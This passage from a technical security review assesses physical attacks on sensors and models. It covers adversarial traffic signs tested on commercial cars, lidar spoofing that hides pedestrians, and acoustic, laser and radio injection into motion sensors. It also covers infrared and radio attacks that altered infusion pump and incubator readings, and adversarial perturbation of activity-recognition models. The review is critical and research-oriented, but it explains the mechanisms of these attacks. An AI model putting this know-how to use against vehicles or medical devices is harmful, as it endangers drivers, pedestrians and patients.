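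The calculation applies to any product that acts on a single detection, including a worn device that raises an alarm the first time its model detects a fall. An attacker would find it easier to cause a false alarm on such a device than to make it miss a fall. The Pixel Watch, by contrast, places an emergency call only after three conditions are met.

To apply the formulas, Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with the three hiding attacks, recorded them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and tested them against research models. The table gives the success rate per sign, calculated for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of memory times up to one second. The transfer results are averages over six models.

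| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, per sign | Transferred, per frame | Transferred, per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ and FTE do worse per sign against the model they were designed for than against other models, although they do better per frame. Each attack usually failed on one stretch of road. FTE, for example, hid the sign from its target model in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The per-sign success rate is the product of the rates for all the stretches, so one very low rate makes the whole result low.

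The calculation also reverses the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks. In the white-box test of SIB, which has a version of each, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but its calculated success per sign was 45.1%, against 87.6% for the appearing version's fake sign. When transferred to other models, the hiding version reached 12.4% and the appearing version 64.2%. Refinements to fake signs add little to their success per sign. One published improvement raised the success of an RP₂ fake sign from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but its success per sign rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

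### How far the rooftop results reach

The commercial-device test covered one site, one low speed and one kind of weather, without traffic, rain or darkness. It included only hiding attacks, so the prediction that fake signs are easier was not tested on these four cars. The researchers measured a symbol on a display, so the test does not show whether any car would have braked or kept going because of it. Map data probably did not interfere, since no map contains a temporary sign on a car park roof.

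Three drives per combination is very few. An attack that works half the time would fail all three drives in one case out of eight. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the 28 failed combinations account for 84 drives without a success. The researchers stopped at three because testing one car already took more than two hours, and 30 drives per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

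The researchers estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their tests don't support a figure that high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Fake signs on two more cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that a sign detector classifies as a particular road sign. They printed the posters 60 cm square and tested them on two commercial cars, trying to make one display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning of children crossing.

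Each car drove past the poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory, so that one success could not count twice. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays, and the fake sign appeared in 97% of drives.

This result fits the prediction that fake signs are easier, but it does not isolate the effect of memory, because the posters also transferred between detectors much better than older patterns. In a digital test on eight detectors, SIB's fake stop sign succeeded 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for but only 17.0% on average, while the new method averaged 82.7%. In an outdoor test with the researchers' own camera and a research detector, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues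 expect memory to raise even the night-time rate to full success on a car, but they tested the cars only by day.

People can notice the posters. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the image contained a real sign of the relevant type, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. However, an odd-looking poster may still go unchallenged at the roadside.

Two other sign attacks were not tested on commercial cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edge of a sign. Its physical test used A4 prints, far smaller than real signs, with some photographs taken from half a metre away. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) also tested research models, digitally and physically. The hardest error to cause was misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different. That error is also one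 of the more dangerous, since it could lead a car to drive through a junction without stopping.

### From the display to the steering

Evidence that a fake or hidden sign changes how a car drives comes mostly from simulation. In ten simulated runs by Ma and colleagues, the car stopped every time for their fake stop sign but never for the older attacks, which it recognised too late to react.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measured steering on real hardware, but with two small research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second in 13-second runs. Most of its attacks assume that the attacker has already compromised the vehicle's software. In the one physical attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track, and the vehicles steered well away from their normal course. They followed the road with a single camera, so they could not check the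 lines against another sensor. The false lines added almost nothing to the computing load, while computing a strong adversarial example inside the vehicle for each frame slowed its processing noticeably, which a monitor could detect.

### Lidar spoofing on commercial sensors

Many self-driving vehicles also use lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections to calculate distances. Each measurement becomes a point in a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. In lidar spoofing, a form of signal injection, an attacker fires laser pulses into the sensor so that it records false reflections. Distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a timing error of ten billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres. An attacker can inject points that look like an object or displace the points of a real object until it disappears from the picture.

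Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, observed that earlier researchers had nearly always attacked one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016, and had assumed they could inject any shape. Their study covered nine commercial sensors, with the main measurements on seven. Against the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points from up to ten metres away, which is enough to draw a car. The errors were roughly 10 cm within a frame and 35 cm between frames.

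It was the only one of the seven on which they could draw a chosen shape. To draw one, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire. Newer sensors randomize their timing or send pulses in a coded pattern, called a pulse fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

Removing an object requires less precision. The attacker floods the sensor with so many pulses that some arrive during every measurement, and the real points scatter to random distances or vanish.

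| Sensor | Year | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 2019 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Intel L515 | 2019 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
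| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |
| Robosense Helios | 2021 | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |

The counts do not show which sensors are more secure, because some sensors record far more points than others. The Ouster's count is low because the researchers lacked a laser at its unusual wavelength. On the newer sensors, most injected points land at unpredictable distances, so a high count does not mean the attacker can create a convincing fake car.

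Sato and colleagues used stored driving data to simulate how such errors would affect object detectors. Random timing reduced the success rate of injecting a false car from 100% to an average of 30% against one common detector. The same detector trained on a different dataset still detected the false car every time, so the protection also depends on the software behind the sensor. In their physical test of removal, flooding hid five real cars from a research detector for more than ten seconds.

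### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Those measurements used short distances. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to find a moving lidar and keeps the attacking laser pointed at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the researchers used the device to try to hide the pedestrian from research detectors. They made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded at 60 km/h, and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

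| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: found without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

At 20 to 40 metres, the Horizon detector found the pedestrian in every frame without the attack and in almost none with it. The researchers give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car at that speed could not stop in time if it detected the pedestrian any closer. The attack did not weaken at higher speeds.

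The AT128 lidar has a pulse fingerprint, and the researchers designed a new attack to overcome it. The attack clearly worked at long range. But at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so a 50% success rate there is no evidence of an effect. The researchers attributed the drop at close range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's pulses.

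No automated system was driving in these runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable dummy car and hit it, whereas without an attack it stopped seven metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. They report these as demonstrations, without success rates. The vehicle used a VLP-32c, a 2017 sensor without random timing or a pulse fingerprint. They did not combine high speed, a newer sensor and automated driving in one test. The roadside device also relies on a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height.

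Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked three common methods that compare lidar measurements with a map. In tests on real ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres with each method, more than the width of a typical lane.

Whether such errors cause a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack continues without long gaps while the vehicle is close to the object. The Autoware vehicle relied on lidar to detect obstacles, so a car that gives more weight to its cameras or radar might still have stopped.

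## Sound, light and radio signals injected into sensors

Lidar spoofing uses laser light, which a lidar is designed to receive. Most other signal injection is out-of-band, meaning that it uses signals the sensor is not designed to receive. Some of these are the right kind of signal but too strong or too high in frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone designed for speech. Others are the wrong kind, such as sound aimed at an accelerometer or radio waves aimed at a thermometer. Xiao and colleagues use this distinction to organise the field.

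In both cases, the attacker has to get a disturbance into the circuit and then make it produce a believable reading. Yan and colleagues treat these as separate steps and describe many known attacks as chains of five steps or fewer.

### Getting into the circuit

Sound gets into motion sensors through mechanical resonance. The mass on springs inside an accelerometer has a natural frequency, like a child's swing. Small pushes in time with a swing build up, while pushes at other times mostly cancel out. A sound wave is a rapid series of small pushes, so a tone near the natural frequency makes the mass vibrate even when the device is lying still. Trippel and colleagues model the result as a simple sum:

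measured acceleration = s(t) + A₁A₀ · cos(2πFt + φ).

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, A₀ is the strength of the sound and F is its frequency. A₁ is how strongly the mass responds, which is greatest at resonance, and φ is the phase, the point in the cycle where the vibration starts. To check the model, the researchers put an accelerometer on a platform shaking 70 times a second and switched a loud tone on and off above it. The output was the sum of the shaking and the tone. Gyroscopes have a similar structure, and *Siren Song* (2025) applies the same model to the motion sensors in headsets.

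Radio waves usually get in through wires. Any conductor picks up some radio energy, and it does so best when its length L is about a quarter of the wavelength:

L ≈ c / (4f), where c is the speed of light and f the radio frequency.

A 25 cm wire responds best to radio signals at about 300 MHz. The most useful wires for an attacker are those between the transducer and the amplifier, because the true signal there is still weak and the amplifier also boosts the false one. In an experiment described by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, webcams and Bluetooth headsets recorded false audio from a low-power transmitter up to a metre away. The experimenters also used radio waves to inject false signals into the leads of heart devices. Motion sensor chips are much harder to reach by radio. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the chips' parts, which are micrometres across, are too small to act as antennas at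 ordinary radio frequencies.

### Becoming a believable number

A disturbance at thousands or millions of cycles a second does not resemble the signal from a footstep, a spoken word or a room temperature, but three imperfections in ordinary electronics can convert it into a slower signal.

One is saturation. An amplifier multiplies its input x by a constant c, but only up to some limit k:

y = c·x if x ≤ k, and y = c·k if x > k.

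Suppose c is 1, k is 6, and a vibration makes the input alternate between +10 and −10. The output alternates between +6 and −10, so it averages −2, although the input averages zero. The next filter removes the rapid alternation and leaves a steady −2, which an accelerometer reports as constant acceleration.

An attacker can also blind a sensor by saturating it. Some hospital infusion pumps count drops of medicine as they interrupt an infrared beam. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an attack that saturated the detector with an infrared laser, so that the pump missed real drops, and then stopped saturating it, so that the pump counted false ones. The researchers could make the pump deliver too much or too little medicine, but could not control the amount precisely. They worked mostly from 10 cm away but reported success from up to 12 metres.

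Another imperfection is nonlinearity. Real amplifiers and microphones don't multiply their input by exactly the same amount at every strength, and a squared term describes most of the error:

y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x².

This term allows a microphone to record speech from ultrasound that nobody can hear. The attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength in step with the speech signal m(t), which engineers call amplitude modulation. The microphone then receives x = (1 + m(t)) · sin(2πft). Squaring this gives

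x² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² − ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft).

The last term is at about twice the ultrasonic frequency, and a filter removes it. This leaves a constant, the speech signal m(t), and some distortion, which is small if the modulation is weak. Similarly, if someone plays tones of 40,000 and 39,000 Hz, both far above human hearing, the squared term produces a tone at their difference, and the recording contains a 1,000 Hz whistle. Ultrasonic voice commands depend on this effect, as did the radio attack on headsets.

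An attacker can also use the constant ½. Even an unmodulated wave adds a steady offset to the output, which changes a thermometer's reading. In one experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, radio waves passing through a thick wall raised an infant incubator's skin temperature reading by 3.4 °C, or lowered it by 4.5 °C.

The third imperfection, aliasing, arises because a sensor records its signal only at intervals. Aliasing also makes wagon wheels in old films sometimes seem to turn slowly, because a wheel makes almost a whole number of turns between two frames and the film shows only the small difference from a whole number.

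Suppose a sensor takes 100 samples a second and sound makes its mass vibrate at 5,002 Hz. Between one sample and the next, the mass completes 50.02 cycles. The samples contain no trace of the 50 whole cycles, only of the extra 0.02. After 50 samples, or half a second, these extras add up to one full cycle, so the recorded numbers rise and fall twice a second:

recorded frequency = |f − n·fₛ| = |5,002 − 50 × 100| = 2 Hz.

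Here f is the true frequency, fₛ is the sampling rate, and n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. Two cycles a second is close to the rhythm of walking, so a step counter might count steps while the device lies on a table. At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the sensor would report a constant acceleration.

A filter in front of the converter should prevent this by removing everything above half the sampling rate, or 50 Hz in this example. However, real filters cut off gradually, so a strong vibration above that limit can still get through. Software cannot filter it out after conversion, because the resulting false 2 Hz signal has the same frequency as a real one.

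### The first experiments on accelerometers

Engineers knew that loud noise could interfere with gyroscopes before anyone treated it as a security problem. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, researchers in 2015 disabled a drone's gyroscope with a speaker 10 cm away, which let them disrupt the drone but not steer it. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues tried to go further by making accelerometers report values they chose.

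Researchers fixed 40 accelerometers, two of each of 20 models, to a table in a soundproof chamber and hung a speaker 10 cm above them. The speaker played tones from 2,000 to 30,000 Hz at about 110 decibels, roughly as loud as a rock concert, while a circuit board recorded the readings. They counted a model as affected if the average or the spread of its readings changed by at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity.

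By that standard, 17 of the 20 models responded. In 15 of them the readings fluctuated, because the filter let through the vibration, which was then aliased. In 13 the readings shifted steadily, which the researchers attribute to saturation. Eleven models showed both effects. The largest false reading was 0.13 g in one model and 7.9 g in another. Most of the unaffected sensors were physically larger. All six models that the researchers list as typical of fitness devices responded.

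To demonstrate control, the researchers made several sensors output a trace that spelled "WALNUT". On the digital sensors where control depended on aliasing, they could sustain it for only a second or two. On some analogue sensors, connected to a converter with precise timing, they sustained it for up to 30 seconds. When the attack relied on saturation, control lasted as long as the sound did.

These were physical laboratory tests on bare sensors, and a product's casing can change the result. The researchers examined two Samsung phones with the same accelerometer model. The resonance barely changed, but the largest false reading was 2 g in one phone and 0.4 g in the other. They also used the more sensitive phone to control a toy car that the user normally steers by tilting the phone. A sound file playing through the phone's own speaker drove the car forwards and backwards while the phone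 stayed upright.

The other test on a commercial device was the Fitbit experiment, in which about 40 minutes of sound made a Fitbit One count 2,100 steps and earn 21 points in an online rewards scheme. The researchers did not redeem the points. Nobody was wearing the tracker, and the person with most to gain would have been its owner, who could put it next to a speaker at home. The result is weak evidence of whether a stranger could do the same to a tracker on a walking person's wrist.

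### Why attackers can seldom write a chosen signal

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish attacks that merely disturb a sensor's readings from those that inject a waveform the attacker chooses. The Fitbit test needed only a disturbance. Injecting a particular waveform, such as the acceleration of a fall, is much harder, largely because of timing.

In the aliasing example, a 5,000 Hz vibration of strength A shifts the reading by A · cos φ, where φ now depends on when the sensor takes its samples. If A is 1 g, the shift could be anywhere from −1 g to +1 g, and an attacker without feedback from the sensor cannot tell what it is.

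The sampling rate also drifts. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, showed that aliasing magnifies this drift by the factor n:

change in recorded frequency = −n × change in sampling rate.

In the example, n is 50. If the sensor warms up and takes 100.02 samples a second instead of 100, the false walking rhythm falls from 2 Hz to 1 Hz. At 100.04 samples a second, the rhythm disappears and the reading stays constant. Gyroscopes usually resonate at higher frequencies, so n tends to be larger for them. When Tu and colleagues tracked an iPhone's gyroscope for three hours, the sound frequency they needed varied over a range of about 10 Hz.

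According to *TPatch* (2024), a study of attacks on cars, an attacker would have to monitor the victim's sensor readings in real time to stay synchronised, which is difficult when the car is moving. The same problem applies to a watch on a moving arm.

The amplitude is also uncertain, because the strength of the vibration depends on the distance and angle of the speaker, the casing, and how close the tone is to resonance. The false signal adds to the wearer's real movement, which the attacker cannot know in advance. A motion sensor measures along three axes, which respond differently. Some models that Trippel and colleagues tested responded on only one axis, while others responded on all three but at different frequencies. In 2020, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen still listed precise control of all three axes at once as an open question.

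Saturation avoids the timing problem because the steady shift exists before the sensor takes any samples, but it does not remove the uncertainty about amplitude or the other axes.

### Steering by watching the device

Tu and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had attacked exposed sensors wired to their own circuit boards, where they could read the data as it arrived. Tu's team worked with 25 complete products and assumed an attacker who could practise on an identical device but could not touch the target or read its sensors.

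The researchers used the product's behaviour as feedback. If a self-balancing scooter's motor sped up forwards, for example, its gyroscope must have registered a forward tilt. A plain tone makes a gyroscope register rotation in alternating directions, so the errors cancel. To prevent this, the researchers turned the sound down whenever the device reacted in the unwanted direction. If the false rotation has a peak speed of A, this gives an average of A/π in the desired direction. Their second method switched between two nearby frequencies at the right moments to reverse the unwanted half of each cycle, which doubles the average to 2A/π. With the first method, a stationary iPhone half a metre from the speaker recorded almost three full turns in about 25 seconds.

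The table groups the products by type. The last column gives the greatest distance at which the researchers could produce any visible effect on at least one product of that type.

| Products | Tested | Controlled | Farthest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-balancing scooters and a unicycle | 4 | 3 | 2.9 m |
| Self-balancing robots | 2 | 1 | 7.8 m |
| Camera stabilisers | 2 | 2 | 1.8 m |
| Eating aids for people with tremors | 2 | 0 | 0.1 m |
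| Motion-controlled computer mice | 2 | 2 | 2.5 m |
| Motion-controlled screwdrivers | 3 | 1 | 2.6 m |
| Headsets and a hand controller | 3 | 2 | 2.4 m |
| Smartphones | 6 | 6 | 7.7 m |
| Soldering iron | 1 | 0 | 1.1 m |

The researchers controlled 17 of the 25 products, slightly affected two more, and made another four malfunction. They estimate that control is possible only at about a half or a third of the distances in the table, depending on the method. For the phone listed at 7.7 metres, the maximum distance for control would be between 2.6 and 3.9 metres. Later surveys still cite the largest figures in the table, 7.7 or 7.8 metres, as the range of the attack.

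The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers worked indoors, using a 50-watt amplifier and a horn to focus the sound. They adjusted the sound by hand on devices that were mostly stationary, and lifted the scooters' wheels off the ground. They acknowledge that a rider's movements could counteract the attack and that a moving target would be hard to follow.

The tests included no fitness trackers or smartwatches. The results also apply less directly to step counting than the number of controlled products suggests, because all 17 were controlled through their gyroscopes, whereas step counters use accelerometers. Attacks through the accelerometer made three products malfunction but gained no control over them. A malfunction can still matter if the product follows a simple rule. For example, the soldering iron goes to sleep when its accelerometer detects no movement, and sound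 repeatedly woke it and heated its tip.

An attacker with software on the device has a much easier task. Tu and colleagues wrote an Android app that read the phone's gyroscope and adjusted the sound from the phone's own speaker to match. The app rotated the heading in Google Maps by more than a full turn in about half a minute, then turned it back. At the time, apps and even web pages could read the motion sensors of iPhones and Android phones without asking permission.

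### Later work: constant correction and easier goals

Later researchers applied these ideas to more complicated machines. *HEMA* (Yedla Ravi, Kabir and Ray, 2025), which describes a teaching kit for such attacks, mentions studies of drones and of the system that keeps a skidding car stable. The work on cars was validated in simulation.

The most complete recent demonstration is *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), which attacked camera drones that follow a chosen person or vehicle. Sound disturbed the gyroscope in the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps the camera steady, and the false readings made the gimbal turn the camera. The tracking software then confused its target with another person or object nearby.

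This goal does not require a precise waveform, because the camera only has to drift far enough in roughly the right direction. The attacker monitors the gimbal and, whenever the camera starts to move the wrong way, shifts the sound by half a cycle to reverse the false rotation. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the drift in the sampling rate.

In simulated tracking runs based on measurements of two commercial gimbals, the tracking software switched to the wrong target 75.0% of the time and lost its target another 18.6% of the time. In bench and flight tests on one commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time overall. The attackers knew the gimbal model but not the tracking software.

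In the main version of the attack, the constant correction requires someone to have already attached a small sound source to the drone and a motion sensor to its gimbal, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician. Li and colleagues suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could replace the sound source and that cameras could estimate the gimbal's direction. For a watch, the equivalent of the main version would be a device fixed to the watch or its strap, which the wearer would have a good chance of noticing.

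### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by range, equipment cost, equipment size and how much the attacker must know about the sensor. The table summarises their ratings for attacks that falsify or block readings.

| Signal | Range | Equipment cost | Equipment size | Knowledge of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or ultrasound at microphones | Up to about 20 m | Under $100 to $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed | None |
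| Sound or ultrasound at motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Under $100 in the cheapest cases | Backpack to fixed | Resonant frequency |
| Laser | Over 10 m at light sensors, 25 m at microphones | Under $100 to blind a light sensor, $1,000–5,000 for a microphone | Often hand-held, but fixed for steady aim at long range | None for light sensors |
| Radiated radio interference | Often 10 cm or less, occasionally several metres or more | Often over $5,000, some under $1,000 | Mostly fixed | Frequency at which the wires respond |
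| Interference conducted through cables | Over 10 m in the best cases | From a few hundred dollars to over $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed | Frequency at which the circuit responds |

These are ranges across many experiments, so the longest distance and the lowest price in a row may come from different attacks. Xiao and colleagues note that long-range ultrasound equipment tends to be less portable. The 7.7 metres they give for motion sensors is the distance at which Tu and colleagues saw any effect on a phone, not the distance at which they controlled it.

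Acoustic attacks quickly become impractical with distance. Every time the distance doubles, the sound pressure halves, a loss of about 6 decibels. To produce the 110 decibels of the *WALNUT* tests at a sensor one metre away instead of 10 cm, a speaker would need 100 times the power. Tu and colleagues calculate that eight identical speakers working in step could in theory reach eight times as far as one, but they would be hard to aim at a moving wrist. The wearer would also usually hear an attack on an accelerometer, because accelerometers tend to resonate at audible frequencies, while gyroscopes often resonate in the ultrasonic range. An attack on a worn step counter might involve a piercing tone as loud as a rock concert.

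Lasers carry much further than sound, but they need a clear line to the sensor and a steady aim. Radio waves can pass through walls and clothing, but the power required rises steeply with distance. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe tests in which researchers injected voice commands into a phone by using its headphone cable as an antenna. This took 40 watts at two metres and 200 watts at four, with a field strength close to the safety limit for people. When the same researchers sent the signal through the power wiring to a charging phone, half a watt was enough at up to 10 metres. Such conducted interference matters more for bedside monitors and charging devices than for a watch, which normally runs on its battery while worn.

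### A prediction about flexible sensors

Some newer wearables use soft, thin sensors that bend with the skin. Xiao and colleagues predict that these will be more susceptible to light and radio interference than ordinary sensors. They base this on sensors with exposed membranes, such as microphones and barometers, which have repeatedly proved vulnerable. Flexible sensors, including some thermal films and infrared detectors, also have exposed membranes, and designers trying to save weight often leave out proper shielding.

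Xiao and colleagues list this prediction among the possibilities that nobody had explored, and they report no attack on a flexible sensor. The argument is plausible, particularly for radio, because the conductors in a flexible patch can be centimetres long, which makes them much better antennas than the parts inside a chip. The case for light is weaker when the sensor lies against the skin, because the patch and the body block most outside light. The prediction also does not cover the accelerometers in most current watches, which are rigid, packaged chips like those Trippel and colleagues tested.

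## Activity recognition from worn motion sensors

A simple step counter counts false accelerometer readings as steps. Many wearables also use a machine-learning model to infer from their readings whether the wearer is walking, sitting, climbing stairs or falling. Researchers have published attacks on such models since 2019, but in the main studies they changed stored data and never disturbed a sensor on a person.

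### From acceleration to a label

The software treats each of an accelerometer's three axes as a channel, a separate series of numbers. A gyroscope adds three more. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024) uses a typical arrangement in which accelerometers take 50 readings a second and the software cuts the stream into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds. With three channels, a window contains 384 numbers. Walking at two steps a second produces about five peaks in a window. Sitting produces three nearly flat lines, whose levels show which way gravity pulls on the device.

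The software can then summarise each window as a list of features, such as the average and spread of each channel, and give the list to a classifier. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed 45 features per window. Alternatively, a convolutional neural network can take the raw readings. It slides short filters, each ten readings long in this case, along the window, and each filter responds to a particular shape, such as a sudden jolt. Later layers combine these responses into a score for each activity, and the highest-scoring activity becomes the label.

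An attack on features is less physically realistic than an attack on raw readings, because a researcher who edits the features directly can create a combination that no movement would produce, such as an average higher than the maximum. An attacker near the wearer can change the features only by changing the readings.

### Accuracy under attack

The first study of this kind, *Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019), was a digital test that altered both features and raw signals. Simple attacks cut the accuracy of a deep neural network from 95.1% to 3.4%, and that of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%. Random guessing among a dozen activities would be right about 8% of the time, so the deep neural network did worse than guessing.

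These figures count any wrong label as a success. Causing a chosen wrong label was harder in the 2024 study by Sah and Ghasemzadeh. They scaled all their data to run from −1 to 1 and let an attack change each value by at most 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9 (the limit ε). If the original readings ran from −2 g to +2 g, these limits would correspond to 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.8 g. At the smallest limit, a one-step gradient attack with full knowledge of a convolutional network caused a wrong label in 74.09% of windows, but produced the chosen label, "sitting", in only 8.62%. An attack that took 50 small steps caused a wrong label in 86.91% and the label "sitting" in 64.83%. The strongest method tested succeeded almost every time at both tasks.

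### Transfer between models, people, body positions and datasets

An attacker who doesn't have the target model has to rely on transferability. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested this with three public datasets:

- UCI has 30 people who performed six activities in a laboratory with a phone at the waist.
- MHEALTH has ten people who performed 12 activities outside the laboratory with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle.
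- Daily Log has seven people who went about their normal routines with a phone and a watch, and chose where to wear them.

In each test, the researchers computed adversarial examples on a source model they knew completely and gave them to a separate target model. They counted each window as one attempt and excluded windows that the target model already misclassified. The table gives the success they reported across several attack methods, in most rows at the most favourable value of ε.

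| What changed between source and target | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method only | Generally high, lower on Daily Log | Up to 76.77% on MHEALTH, often 0% on Daily Log |
| People | High on UCI and MHEALTH, lower on Daily Log | Low on all three, 0% on Daily Log |
| Position: wrist to chest | Over 90% | Up to 80% |
| Position: chest to ankle | 0–40% | Almost 0% |
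| Position: ankle to wrist | Up to 98% | 0% |
| Dataset: UCI to MHEALTH | Up to 40.23% | 0% |
| Dataset: Daily Log to UCI | Up to 82.52% | Up to 11.70% |
| Dataset: MHEALTH to Daily Log | Up to 39.98% | 0% |

Attackers have a fair chance of causing an error in an unfamiliar model, but they usually fail to force a particular label when the people, sensor position or dataset differ from those used to develop the attack. This is a serious obstacle to attacking a commercial watch, because its maker trains the model on private data from other people, probably with a different sensor.

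The result from wrist to chest is the exception, and the explanations for it are weak. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together, but they tested only three pairs of positions, and attacks between the ankle and wrist, which are far apart, had a 98% success rate at causing errors of any kind. They also argue that attacks transfer when two models have learned similar patterns, which should affect how accurately the target model labels the source sensor's unaltered data. The chest model labelled only 23.58% of unaltered wrist windows correctly, close to the wrist model's 19.89% on ankle windows. Yet targeted attacks had an 80% success rate from wrist to chest and 0% from ankle to wrist. Perhaps the chest model tends to label unfamiliar wrist data as "sitting".

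The results at larger values of ε also need caution. No attack from UCI to MHEALTH caused errors in more than 0.19% of windows when ε was 0.1. The 40.23% figure required an ε of 0.9, which allows each reading to move by almost half of the full range. A disturbance that large might confuse the model whatever its shape. Unlike the thermal-coat study, this study includes no comparison with random changes of the same size.

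The position tests also don't reproduce an attack on a worn sensor. The chest model received altered recordings from a wrist, which a chest sensor would never produce. If an attacker added a signal to a chest sensor, the recording would combine the chest's movement with that signal. The experiment doesn't show how a model would classify that combination.

### One hacked device out of three

Some systems combine several worn devices, and an attacker may control only one. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) simulated this with the MHEALTH recordings. In its scenario, devices on the chest, wrist and ankle send 23 channels to a server, which labels the activity in each ten-second window of 500 readings. The attacker knows the server's model and has hacked the ankle device, which lets them read and change its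 nine accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer channels. This too was a digital test, with an ε of 0.3.

The researchers trained the target model on eight people and attacked the recordings of the other two. A second neural network, called the generator, took the ankle readings and calculated what to add to them. To train the generator, the attacker needs some idea of what the chest and wrist sensors record at the same time, so the researchers compared attackers with different levels of this knowledge. Every attack was meant to make the model assign a chosen label, and the researchers measured success as the share of time slots that received that label.

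When the attacker had trained the generator on the victims' real chest and wrist readings, for every pair of activities more than half the time slots received the label the attacker chose. Getting raised arms labeled as bent knees always worked, while getting jogging labeled as running was among the hardest changes. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had to estimate the other sensors' readings from recordings of five other people, and even less often with recordings of three. With three people, raised arms were still often labeled as walking, but attempts to get them labeled as jogging or jumping mostly failed.

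The choice of the ankle helped the attacker. A model that used only the ankle device recognised at least 88% of the windows of every activity, whereas a model that used only the wrist device recognised 53% of the walking windows. Someone who hacked a watch might therefore have less influence over the combined result. The attack could also be detected, because the altered ankle readings looked very different from those of the activity the attacker wanted the model to report. Kurniawan and colleagues note that the altered readings might also not match those from the untouched sensors.

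More recent work has raised the success rate of digital attacks but has not tested them on people wearing the sensors. In *STAR-RL*, Kurniawan (2026) altered MHEALTH data from all three devices and reported 95.20% success with targeted attacks, compared with 88.60% for a standard method that takes many small steps. For each activity, the software targeted the label that the model already confused with it most often, rather than one the attacker chose freely.

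STAR-RL is also meant to hide its changes in gyroscopes and magnetometers, because their signals are naturally noisier. By the study's measure, 51.35% of the change went into those sensors. They supply 12 of the 23 channels (52%), so an even spread across all channels would have given them about the same share.

### The missing physical test

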